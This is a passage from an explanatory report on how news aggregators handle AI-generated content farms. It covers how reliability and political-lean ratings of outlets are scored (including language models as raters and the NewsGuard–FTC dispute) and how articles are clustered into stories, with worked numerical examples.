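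Neither list shows how much of this material an aggregator lets through. Of the 8,900 sites that Next had identified by December 2025, only 251 (under 3%) had ever been among Discover's top 1,000. But a site can pay for itself even if it gets in only occasionally.

### Partner feeds that nobody checks

MSN's failures had a different cause. Microsoft chooses its partner publishers and republishes their articles on MSN, the default home page of its Edge browser. In 2020 it laid off dozens of the journalists who selected and edited stories for the site, and relied more on software.

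CNN reported in November 2023 that MSN had featured a false story claiming that President Biden had fallen asleep during a moment of silence for victims of the Maui wildfires. Another story promoted a conspiracy theory that Democrats were orchestrating a rise in Covid-19 cases. The headline of an obituary had called a former basketball player "useless". All three came from partner publishers. Microsoft said it was working with its partners to identify and fix such problems. The sites that MSN recommended in France in 2025 and 2026 suggest that machine-written news still reaches its readers.

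NewsBreak, an American local news app, combines licensed articles from large outlets with material its software collects from the web. On 24 December 2023 it published a story about a Christmas Day murder in Bridgeton, New Jersey. The local police said three days later that nothing like it had happened, and NewsBreak removed the story the next day. When Reuters investigated the app in June 2024, NewsBreak had more than 50 million monthly users. The company told Reuters that the false information had come from the content source. That explains the error, but it also means that a report of a killing had reached the public without anyone ringing the police. (Reuters found errors in NewsBreak's own AI rewrites as well.)

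Contracts let an aggregator punish a partner afterwards, but they don't ensure that anyone checks individual articles. A partner can also start using AI long after it has signed.

### What the defences cost

Google's assurance that it blocks the vast majority of spam can be true while readers still see a lot of it. Suppose 1,000 new sites appear, of which 950 are content farms and 50 are genuine. A filter stops 98% of the farms and wrongly stops 10% of the genuine sites, so 19 farms and 45 genuine sites get through. If each farm publishes 40 articles a day and each genuine newsroom publishes four, the aggregator receives 760 farm articles and 180 genuine ones. A stricter filter would help, but it would also stop more of the real newsrooms. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 40 articles, which is roughly what the Star Wars copyist managed.)

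Duplicate detection is supposed to catch copying without judging the site. A common method cuts two texts into overlapping sequences of words and measures what fraction of the sequences appear in both. The sentence "Inspectors have found a new strain of wheat rust in two districts" contains ten three-word sequences. If a copyist changes "strain" to "type", seven remain. The two versions have 13 distinct sequences between them, so the overlap is 7/13, or 54%, which is easy to spot. If AI rewrites the sentence as "Officials in two districts report an unfamiliar form of wheat rust", the overlap falls to 2/17, or 12%.

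Software that compares meaning would catch the rewrite, but it would also match articles by two reporters who covered the same event independently. Once it finds a match, it still has to determine which article came first. If Google's crawler visits a small newspaper less often than a busy content farm, the copy may look like the original.

Spam policies let Google act against a whole site. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes an automatic update in August 2026 that reportedly targeted mass-produced AI articles. The Brown Brothers exposé came out the following month, so the update evidently had not solved the problem.

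In early November, Google manually removed nine large sites from Discover in France. They had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed there. Google's email to one publisher mentioned large-scale content abuse and showing Google's software a different page from the one readers saw. These details come from *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), Le Fil IA's summary of a report by Next. AI agents wrote the summary and no human read it before publication, so the details need some caution. Four of the nine sites used web addresses belonging to two established news brands, Ouest-France and 20 Minutes, whose subcontractor ran the sites.

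An allow-list would have trouble with those four, because they had an approved publisher's reputation behind them, but it would have kept out the solar project's website. Malcolm Coles, the consultant who spotted the British stories, wants Google to show only trusted publishers in Discover again, or else filter much harder for accuracy. An aggregator could build such a list from reliability ratings, but a new outlet may wait a long time for a rating. 404 Media was less than six months old when it exposed the copies in Google News, and a strict list might well have excluded it.

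In December 2025 Andy Almeida, of Google's Trust and Safety team, said Discover had only "minimal alignment" with search rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025) paraphrased him as saying that Google keeps Discover open so that small publishers who rank poorly in search still have a chance. He agreed that Google had to balance this against spam. But his slide described the loose connection as a help in fighting new kinds of abuse, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Discover now less aligned with search rankings*.

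A year later, Google had partly changed course. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* that at the same annual event in Zurich in December 2026, Google said Discover now used search signals that target AI slop. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* that an eligibility check also filters out low-quality content and sites that break Google's policies. For small publishers, much depends on how that check treats a site with no history. Google's February update judged expertise topic by topic, which suits a specialist like the farming newspaper once it has an archive. A newsroom that opened last week has no archive, so it may at first be hard for the software to distinguish from a content farm.

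## How an outlet's reliability and political lean are scored

Aggregators that want to admit only trustworthy publishers rarely have the staff to vet thousands of them, but they can use ratings from organisations that assess news outlets. A reliability rating measures how accurate and accountable an outlet is, while a political-lean rating places it on a scale from left to right. The two ratings are easy to confuse because some organisations publish both.

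### NewsGuard's hundred points

NewsGuard, the company that counts machine-written news sites, also scores outlets from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria, and an outlet gets either all or none of the points for each.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
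| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

An analyst examines the site and drafts a report. If the site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the report.

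Suppose the farming newspaper is accurate, but has published no corrections for a year and names its owner only in a copyright notice. It loses 12.5 points for publishing no corrections and 7.5 for how it discloses its owner, and scores 80, which NewsGuard calls "generally credible". The larger deduction may be unfair, because NewsGuard wants to see at least one correction a year and a small, careful newspaper may have had nothing to correct.

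NewsGuard accepts that all-or-nothing scoring is less precise, but says partial credit is not feasible when people rate thousands of sites. An outlet that publishes a lot of false content loses 22 points, and probably the 18 for responsible reporting too. If it passes everything else, it still scores 60, which NewsGuard calls "credible with exceptions". NewsGuard's *Note to Users* says 60 was also the lowest score to earn a green label, before the company replaced its red and green labels with the exact score. An aggregator that admits every outlet above a certain score should therefore check which criteria each one failed.

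The criteria barely address selective coverage, which many people count as "fake news". An outlet that selects stories one-sidedly can fail if it hides its point of view, but it can pass if it states that view openly.

### Three other raters

Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, gives each outlet separate labels for lean and factual reporting. Its reviewers judge lean mainly by the economic and social positions an outlet supports. They judge factual reporting by failed fact-checks, sourcing and openness about ownership, among other things.

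Ad Fontes Media rates an outlet by combining the scores of a sample of its articles or programmes. Three analysts, one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, each score an item from 0 to 64 for reliability and from −42 (left) to +42 (right) for bias. If they give an article bias scores of +12, +6 and +3, its average is +7. Averaging cancels out the analysts' own politics only if their biases are about equally strong, and a panel chosen to balance American politics may not suit a newspaper in Finland.

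AllSides rates only political lean, using five labels from left to right, and says that its ratings do not measure accuracy. In its blind surveys, people of different political views rate articles without seeing which outlet published them. The NewsLens experiments showed why hiding the name helps. Panels of editors from the left, centre and right also review outlets.

### What goes wrong when the scores are confused

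Here are four invented outlets, with reliability from 0 to 100 and lean from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

| Outlet | Reliability | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing magazine | 90 | −7 |
| Conservative daily | 85 | +6 |
| Pension rumour site | 20 | 0 |
| Far-right rumour site | 25 | +9 |

An aggregator that treats the political centre as the most trustworthy position will rank a nonpartisan site that spreads pension rumours above reliable outlets that lean left or right. This is a realistic danger, because the false stories about driving licences and state pensions that spread through Google Discover favoured no party, so a lean rating would not have flagged them.

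Choosing only reliable outlets does not guarantee a balanced page. An aggregator that admits every outlet scoring above 75 for reliability keeps both the left-leaning magazine and the conservative daily. If its pool contains ten such magazines and two such dailies, the page will lean heavily to the left.

### Do raters agree with each other?

In a 2023 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites, including those from Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check. The sets generally correlated highly with one another. The researchers then estimated missing ratings and extracted the factor the sets had in common, which gave them a single quality score for each of 11,520 websites.

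High correlations mean that raters put outlets in a similar order, but they can still disagree about how reliable each outlet is. If one rater gives three outlets 80, 60 and 40, and another gives them 60, 40 and 20, the correlation is perfect. But an aggregator with a minimum score of 50 would admit two outlets using the first set of ratings and only one using the second. Raters may also share assumptions about what good journalism looks like, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

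Ordinary people can also judge outlets' reliability well. In two survey experiments published in 2019, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked a total of 1,010 Americans how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted them. The sources included mainstream outlets, highly partisan websites and sites that published invented stories. Democrats trusted the mainstream outlets more than Republicans did, but both groups trusted them more than the other sites. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

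The sources came from three very different groups, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be among, say, 60 regional newspapers. The crowd also did much worse when the researchers counted only ratings from people who knew the outlet. People tended to distrust outlets they had never heard of, which helped them rate fake news sites correctly but would also give the farming newspaper a low score.

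### Language models as raters

Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues say in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (2025) that experts can take months to evaluate one outlet, which may have changed by then. A language model can return a rating in seconds.

In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer asked ChatGPT to rate the credibility of more than 7,000 outlets in various languages from 0 to 1, given only their names. Pratelli and colleagues report that its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with expert ratings. If the scores have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the model and the experts would rank two randomly chosen outlets in the same order about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. This level of agreement is too low for an aggregator to rely on when deciding which outlets to exclude.

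Yang and Menczer later tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.79 on average) than with experts' ratings (0.50), so ratings from several models are not independent of one another. Larger models often gave no rating for outlets they had too little information about, while smaller models made more mistakes. By default, all nine models' ratings favoured liberal outlets. When the researchers gave a model a partisan role, its ratings shifted in favour of outlets aligned with that party.

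Models have done better at guessing lean. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) compared GPT-4's labels, based only on an outlet's web address, with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. The correlation was 0.89 for the outlets GPT-4 labelled, but it left about two-thirds of the list unlabelled. It labelled little-known sites less often and less accurately. Those are the sites an aggregator most needs help with, since the lean of an outlet like the New York Times is already well known. GPT-4's labels were also slightly further left than the human ones.

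Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared models from Google, OpenAI and Meta with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 2,000 outlets. They also studied which words the models associated with credibility. In a later version, the researchers warned that models could reach verdicts similar to those of experts through a different process, with political asymmetries and a tendency to mistake a text's style for its reliability. A content farm could exploit that tendency, since sober prose is now easy to produce.

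Asking a language model more detailed questions about an outlet seems to help. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes a method that asks a model a series of questions based on professional fact-checkers' criteria and combines the answers. The method clearly outperformed simpler ones.

Pratelli and colleagues assessed individual articles. Three experts and a language model answered the same questions about 352 Italian news articles, producing 6,081 answers on six criteria. The model agreed well with the experts about the type of article, whether it opened with a factual summary, and whether it attacked a person or group. Agreement was only fair on bias and sensational language.

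The study is a useful test outside English, but the researchers left out criteria such as ownership, funding and editorial independence because the text of an article seldom reveals them. NewsGuard gives 25 of its 100 points to such criteria. The models in all of these studies are also much weaker than those of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors. A better model with web access could look up an outlet's owner, but only if that information has been published.

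### Balancing the page by lean

Ground News averages the lean ratings that AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check give each outlet, then shows how much of a story's coverage comes from the left, centre and right. Readers can then see when one side is largely ignoring a story. If nine left-leaning outlets, six centrist ones and five right-leaning ones report an event, the split is 45%, 30% and 25%.

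But the percentages depend on the pool of outlets, just as the ranking of the invented scandals did. If the pool has 60 left-leaning outlets and 40 right-leaning ones, and half of each group reports a story, the split is 60% to 40% even though both sides were equally interested. Showing the share of each group that covered the story would avoid this problem.

Software can produce the lean ratings themselves. For *Machine-learning media bias* (2022), Samantha D'Alonzo and Max Tegmark analysed about a million articles from about a hundred newspapers, counting how often each newspaper used particular phrases on topics such as immigration. Suppose two newspapers write equally often about immigration, but one uses "undocumented immigrants" 90 times and the other ten times. A program that attributes every use of the phrase to the first newspaper will be right 90% of the time.

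The researchers searched thousands of phrases for the few patterns that explained most of the differences between newspapers. One pattern matched the usual left-right scale and agreed well with human ratings. Another separated newspapers that supported the establishment from those that criticised it, a difference that a left-right label does not capture.

Tegmark also founded Improve the News, the aggregator now called Verity, which applied the research. The method relies less on human judgment to measure lean, though people still have to interpret the patterns. It also measures only wording, so an invented story written in neutral vocabulary would look unbiased.

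Balance can mislead when the evidence is one-sided. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although most climate scientists held the first view. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts held each view on a question. Adding a comment from one expert on each side made people think the experts were more divided, even though the numbers were still visible.

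An aggregator could create the same impression. If 18 outlets report that laboratories have confirmed the wheat fungus and two say the ministry invented it, showing one article of each kind makes the question look open. But an aggregator can balance outlets without balancing claims, because a left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper can both report the laboratory result. It can exclude unreliable outlets first and then balance the rest. Even if it separates facts from narratives, as Verity does, someone still has to decide what counts as a fact, and people may disagree about that when a story is new or politically charged.

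### One score for thousands of articles

An outlet's score is weak evidence about any single article. Suppose an aggregator receives 1,000 articles from highly rated outlets, of which 1% are seriously wrong, and 100 from poorly rated outlets, of which 10% are. Each group contains ten bad articles. Blocking the poorly rated outlets removes half of the bad articles, along with 90 sound ones. That may well be worth doing, but the ten bad articles that remain still appear with a good rating beside them.

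An alternative is to rate each article. Media Bias Detector's *Methodology* describes a University of Pennsylvania project that checked ten news websites' front pages five times a day and collected the 20 most prominent articles from each. GPT-4o scored every article's lean from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). To check these scores, research assistants scored a daily sample of about 20 articles without seeing the model's answers.

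This method can distinguish a conservative newspaper's straight news report from its angry column. But the model tended to label stories about reproductive rights as Democratic, even when they took no side, because it associated the subject with Democratic voters. An aggregator that used such scores to balance its page would sometimes balance articles by subject instead of opinion.

Ratings can also lag behind changes of ownership. The outlets that Brown Brothers Media bought and filled with AI articles still had their old reputations. NewsGuard's criteria penalise undisclosed AI content, but the company updates its ratings only periodically, so an outlet keeps its old rating until an analyst reviews it again. A language model that relies on its training data may also be out of date. An aggregator can shorten the delay by suspending an outlet's rating whenever its owner changes or its output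 rises sharply.

### The political and legal dispute over NewsGuard

American conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of bias. Vazquez calculated for the conservative site NewsBusters that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones (*NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, 2023). Sibarium complained in the conservative Washington Free Beacon that China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, scored more than twice as high as the American channel Newsmax (*A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, 2026).

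NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. The 25-point gap alone doesn't prove that its analysts are biased, since it could also come from the critics' choice of outlets or a real difference in accuracy. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in 2024 that conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did during the 2020 US election, even when the quality ratings came only from Republicans. A fair rater would therefore probably find some gap, though perhaps a smaller one.

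The comparison with China Daily suggests a weakness in scoring outlets by adding up points. A state newspaper earns as many points for labelling its advertisements as an independent one does, and those points can partly make up for misleading coverage.

On 20 May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, demanded NewsGuard's records on its ratings, methods and customers since 2018. The FTC was investigating whether advertising agencies had illegally agreed to keep advertisements off certain outlets. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* notes that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of leading "collusive ad-boycotts". In September 2025, the FTC allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and IPG to merge on conditions that, according to NewsGuard, effectively stopped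 Omnicom from using its ratings.

NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for protected speech. Its complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that it is not the government's role to "un-bias" private expression. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson replied that the FTC had not singled NewsGuard out, because 17 such demands were outstanding and other recipients had not engaged in the same speech. He added that NewsGuard had not changed what it published. NewsGuard said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of the revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

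In April 2026 the advertising companies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled FTC allegations that they had colluded since 2018 to impose common standards against "misinformation". They may no longer direct clients' spending based on views about an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the client explicitly asks. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC then withdrew its demands for data from NewsGuard and two other groups that track misinformation. Later that year, the FTC proposed a similar settlement with Havas, another large agency.

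A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing on 6 October 2026 judges questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The courts are considering what the government may do to a rating company, so a win for either side would not show whether the ratings are accurate. The settlements restrict advertising agencies, so an aggregator can still license the ratings. But if NewsGuard loses much of its advertising income, it may have less money to keep the ratings up to date.

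### Scoring credibility separately from importance

A reliability score can also go wrong when an aggregator mixes it into its measure of importance. If a state-run agency is the first to report a military attack, the event may be very important while the source deserves little trust. A single combined number would hide one of those facts. (Google's source rank, which affects an article's position directly, belongs to the later discussion of ranking.)

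WorldMonitor's *News Credibility Score* sets out a way to keep the two apart. WorldMonitor, a news-monitoring service, calculates the credibility of each headline as follows:

credibility = 0.5 × propaganda score + 0.3 × source tier + 0.2 × corroboration

Each of the three components has a maximum score of 100. The propaganda score is 100 for outlets that WorldMonitor has reviewed and considers independent, 50 for those with state links or a known tilt, 35 for those it has not reviewed and 12 for state-controlled media. The source tier score is 100 for news agencies and official sources, 75 for major outlets, 50 for specialist or regional ones and 25 for the rest. The corroboration score is 20 for each source reporting the event, up to five sources. State-controlled media cannot score above 40 in total.

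| Report | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, without corroboration | 50 + 30 + 0 | 80 |
| RT (Russian state media), without corroboration | 6 + 15 + 0 | 21 |
| RT, with five corroborating sources | 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 | 40 (the cap) |
| Farming newspaper, not yet reviewed, three sources | 17.5 + 15 + 12 | 44.5 |
| Farming newspaper, reviewed as independent, three sources | 50 + 15 + 12 | 77 |

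The table places RT in the specialist or regional tier, an assumption that fits WorldMonitor's total for it. The cap prevents the problem Sibarium complained about, because a state outlet cannot earn a high score by doing well on other measures. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which outlets are state-controlled.

The scheme puts new outlets at a disadvantage. An unlisted, unreviewed site scores 25 without corroboration, barely more than RT, even if its reporters are excellent. WorldMonitor also acknowledges that outlets controlled by the same government may appear to corroborate one another.

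WorldMonitor sorts its news by importance and then by time, and shows credibility as a badge. An urgent RT report can therefore appear at the top, and its low credibility score helps only readers who notice the badge.

Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, propose letting credibility change the order of posts in a feed by a controlled amount. Their method adds up the posts' credibility, giving more weight to posts near the top because readers are more likely to see them. It then subtracts a penalty for every place a post has moved from its original position.

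Suppose three items have credibility scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and the chances of a reader seeing each position are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The original order is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.4. Swapping the first two items raises this to 0.575 but moves two items by one place each. Sorting all three by credibility gives 0.625, with four places of movement. With a penalty of 0.1 for each place moved, the software keeps the original order. At 0.05 it swaps the first two items, and at 0.02 it sorts the whole list.

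The researchers tested the method on posts from X, using credibility scores that combined users' fact-checking notes with a language model's judgment. The method needs only the finished list, so a browser extension could apply it to a feed whose owner keeps the ranking formula secret.

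## How articles are grouped into stories

After an aggregator chooses which publishers to include, it groups, or clusters, their articles into stories. Feeds don't show which articles cover the same event, so software infers this from each article's text and publication time.

### Turning an article into numbers

The software first turns each article into a list of numbers. The traditional method, TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency"), gives every word a weight:

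weight = times the word appears in the article × log(N ÷ n)

N is the number of articles in a large reference collection, and n is the number that contain the word. With 10,000 articles, a word found in ten of them has a weight of log(1,000), or 3, for each use. A word found in all of them, such as "in", has a weight of 0.

Here are three invented headlines:

- A: "Wheat rust found in north"
- B: "Inspectors confirm wheat rust"
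- C: "Inspectors confirm wheat fraud"

A and B report the fungus, while C is about a merchant who sold mislabelled grain. Suppose "rust" has a weight of 3, "wheat", "inspectors" and "fraud" have 2, and "found", "north" and "confirm" have 1. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions):

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

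The software calculates a · b by multiplying the two weights of each shared word and adding the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared weights. A and B share "wheat" and "rust", so a · b is 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. Dividing by √15 × √18 gives 0.79.

| Pair | Similarity if all words count equally | Similarity with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (same event) | 0.45 | 0.79 |
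| B and C (different events) | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| A and C (different events) | 0.22 | 0.29 |

If all words counted equally, the software would pair the second fungus report with the fraud report. TF-IDF avoids this by giving rarer words more weight, so "rust" counts for more than "confirm".

TF-IDF fails when two reporters use different words for the same event. "Crop disease spreads", for example, has a similarity of 0 with headline A. Newer systems therefore use embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But different events of the same kind can also get similar embeddings. *Real-time News Story Identification* (Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sports events, one in Paris and one in Berlin, whose reports would read much alike.

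### Joining a story or starting a new one

*Multilingual Clustering of Streaming News* (Miranda, Znotiņš and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that later systems have built on. The software represents each story by the average of its articles' lists. When a new article arrives, it finds the most similar current story. If the similarity is above a threshold, it adds the article to that story and updates the average. Otherwise, the article starts a new story.

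In the example, headline A arrives first and starts a story. Headline B has a similarity of 0.79 with A. If B joins the story, headline C is compared with the average of A and B, and the similarity is 0.47. The threshold determines whether B and C join the story.

| Threshold | Stories | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A, B and C together | The fraud merges with the fungus |
| 0.6 | A and B together, C alone | Correct |
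| 0.85 | A, B and C all separate | The fungus story splits |

Designers usually set the threshold by testing it on articles that people have already sorted. For instance, *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025), a study of 29 million articles, used pairs that people had graded for whether they told the same story. But a threshold that works for articles about football may fail for articles about elections. Miranda and colleagues improved on a threshold by training a second program to recognise when an article starts a new story, which raised their accuracy score on English articles from 82.8 to 94.1 out of 100.

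Time matters too, because this month's storm may read much like last month's. Miranda and colleagues added a score that falls as the gap t between an article and a story grows:

time score = exp(−t² ÷ 2σ²)

They set σ to 72 hours, so the score is 0.61 after three days, 0.14 after six and 0.004 after ten. Other systems impose a time limit. Škvorc and colleagues let a story span at most ten days, and *Unsupervised Story Discovery from Continuous News Streams via Scalable Thematic Embedding* (2023) describes USTORY, which uses only articles from the latest seven days.

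### How accurate the grouping is

Research on grouping articles into stories goes back to a 1990s programme called Topic Detection and Tracking. Its pilot collection had about 16,000 news agency articles and broadcast transcripts from 1994 and 1995. People had matched 1,382 of these to one of 25 events, such as the Kobe earthquake. The programme defined an event by its place, its time and the people involved, according to *Event-Driven News Stream Clustering using Entity-Aware Contextual Embeddings* (Saravanakumar, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2021).

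Researchers now usually measure accuracy with a score called B-cubed F1. For each article, precision is the share of its cluster that belongs to the same true story. Recall is the share of its true story that is in its cluster. The article itself counts in both. After averaging each over all articles, the researchers combine them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The low threshold merges all three headlines, so recall is 1 but average precision is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.56, which gives an F1 of 0.71. The high threshold puts each headline in its own group, so precision is 1 but average recall is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Papers often report the score multiplied by 100.

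Saravanakumar and colleagues got their best score, 94.8 on a standard set of 8,726 English articles, by combining embeddings, TF-IDF and time. They trained a language model on sets of three articles, two about the same event and one about another, so that the matching pair would get more similar embeddings. They also marked the names of people, places and organisations in the text. The embeddings alone scored only 69.0, compared with 86.4 for TF-IDF, partly because they grouped different football stories together.

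Santos, Mendes and Miranda (2022) grouped articles in several languages at once, using embeddings that place similar sentences close together whatever their language. Their method, described in *Simplifying Multilingual News Clustering Through Projection From a Shared Space*, scored 90.1, compared with 82.1 for *Batch Clustering for Multilingual News Streaming* (2020).

| System | Test articles | B-cubed F1 |
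|---|---|---|
| Miranda and colleagues, 2018 | English | 92.4 |
| Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2021 | Same English set | 94.8 |
| Santos and colleagues, 2022 | Nine languages | 90.1 |
| USTORY, 2023 | Three other English sets | 78.9 to 82.5 |

These scores can hide serious errors because B-cubed gives every article equal weight, which favours systems that group the biggest stories correctly. One story, about Qatar hosting the football World Cup, supplied 1,869 of the 8,726 English test articles. An earlier system scored 94.4 on that set despite producing 484 clusters for only 222 real stories. Saravanakumar and colleagues' system scored just 0.4 points higher but produced 276 clusters, which would look much better on a front page.

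Ordinary news is also harder than the test sets. Škvorc and colleagues used 6,400 Slovene articles from ten days in March 2023, which people had sorted into 4,028 stories. Only 40 stories had more than ten articles, and 3,199 had just one. The researchers used a different measure, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human sorting and 0 is what chance would produce. The best embeddings scored 0.84 when the software could see all the articles at once. When articles arrived in order, as they do at an aggregator, the best score was 0.57. (The first test left out single-article stories, which may explain some of the gap.)

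### Asking a language model whether two articles match

A language model can also judge whether two articles describe the same event. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 articles make about 50 million pairs. The system in *NTS-CoT* (2026) therefore uses embeddings to find a few similar articles and asks the model only about those.

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) compared grouping articles by embeddings with grouping them by a language model. The groups made with embeddings contained the fewest unrelated articles. A small OpenAI model found more of the articles that belonged together and scored higher overall, once it had split news digests into passages about single events.

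In *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave language models articles one at a time and had them assign each to an existing topic or start a new one. The test covered six major news stories, including California's wildfires and South Korea's martial law crisis. Small models had an average B-cubed F1, a measure of grouping accuracy, of 86 when there was one article per event, but 68 when there were ten. Large models stayed between 82 and 87. Even with notes summarising each event, the large models produced the right number of clusters at most 51% of the time. These large models date from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

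Even with better models, designers will have to decide how broad a story should be. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the American central bank, instructs its model to treat reactions to an event as a separate event. Under that rule, the discovery of the wheat fungus, an export ban and the minister's resignation might be three stories with ten articles each. A broader definition would group them into one story with 30. Both choices are reasonable, but they could produce different front pages.

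### How Google's patent connects the scores

Google's patent *Methods and apparatus for clustering news content* (US 8,225,190), granted in 2012, goes back to an application filed in September 2002, the month Google News launched. The patent describes clustering as part of a larger system in which the scores of publishers, stories and articles affect one another.

The software first scores each publisher on how much it publishes, how much of that is original, how quickly it reports events and how good its work is. People can judge quality directly, or the software can estimate it from circulation, visits or links. The best 5% to 10% of publishers become "golden" sources.

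The software then clusters articles, possibly only those from golden sources. It uses TF-IDF and can give extra weight to titles, opening sentences and names. Within each cluster, it groups near-identical articles into sub-clusters and treats the earliest article in each as the original. A cluster scores higher if it has more originals, newer originals or better publishers. It also scores higher if it contains many sub-clusters, which are a sign of varied coverage.

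Finally, the software sorts the articles inside the cluster by adjusted age. It treats an article from a golden source as some hours younger than it is, and it also adjusts for the size of the article's sub-cluster. In the patent's example, two articles have an adjusted age of ten hours. The software lowers that age to eight hours for the article in a sub-cluster of 20 and raises it to twelve for the article in a sub-cluster of ten.

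If the software identifies the farming newspaper's report as the original, the newspaper's originality score rises. Its next article then adds more to a story's score and appears higher within that story. If the software instead treats a broadcaster's copy as the original, the broadcaster gets that advantage. A higher position also attracts more visits, which may count towards a publisher's quality and so reinforce the effect.

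A patent lists possible designs, so this one does not show which of them Google News used in 2012 or uses now.

### Fifty copies of one report

Suppose 50 websites carry one news agency's report of a celebrity divorce, while 12 newspapers send their own reporters to a dam failure. The divorce leads by 50 to 12 if the software counts articles, but the dam failure leads by 12 to 1 if it counts original reports. The reprints are some evidence of the divorce story's importance if 50 editors chose to run it, but much weaker evidence if the websites publish the agency's feed automatically.

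*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of a larger collection and so missed many matching copies.

The researchers examined 150 pairs that their software had matched, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. They judged 123 to be real copies. Of these, 52 came from news agencies, 40 were articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material, and most of the rest were press releases. An aggregator that removes only agency copy would miss more than half of these copies.

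*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how newspapers shorten agency reports to fit the space they have, so copies are often not identical. Metales and colleagues' software compared overlapping five-word sequences and caught 92% of reprints edited in this way. At that rate, it would miss four of 50 such reprints, which would then look like independent reports. The software caught none of the copies that language models had reworded.

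The researchers then tried comparing names, numbers and quotations, since a rewrite usually keeps them while a second reporter finds new ones. They flagged an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were new. This caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked the same agency report or press release, because they usually add details of their own. An aggregator using this test would still count many of those articles as independent.

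Copies of a report can also mislead a language model. Metales and colleagues gave phi4, a fairly small Microsoft model, false claims about invented people. It accepted 21% of them after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets.

### Split stories and events that never become one

A story with 30 articles should rank above one with 20, but it ranks below it if the software splits it into clusters of 18 and 12. Splits often happen early, when the first reports emphasise different things. In Škvorc and colleagues' test, articles about a Slovene photographer, Darja Štravs Tisu, ended up in several clusters with nearly identical keywords.

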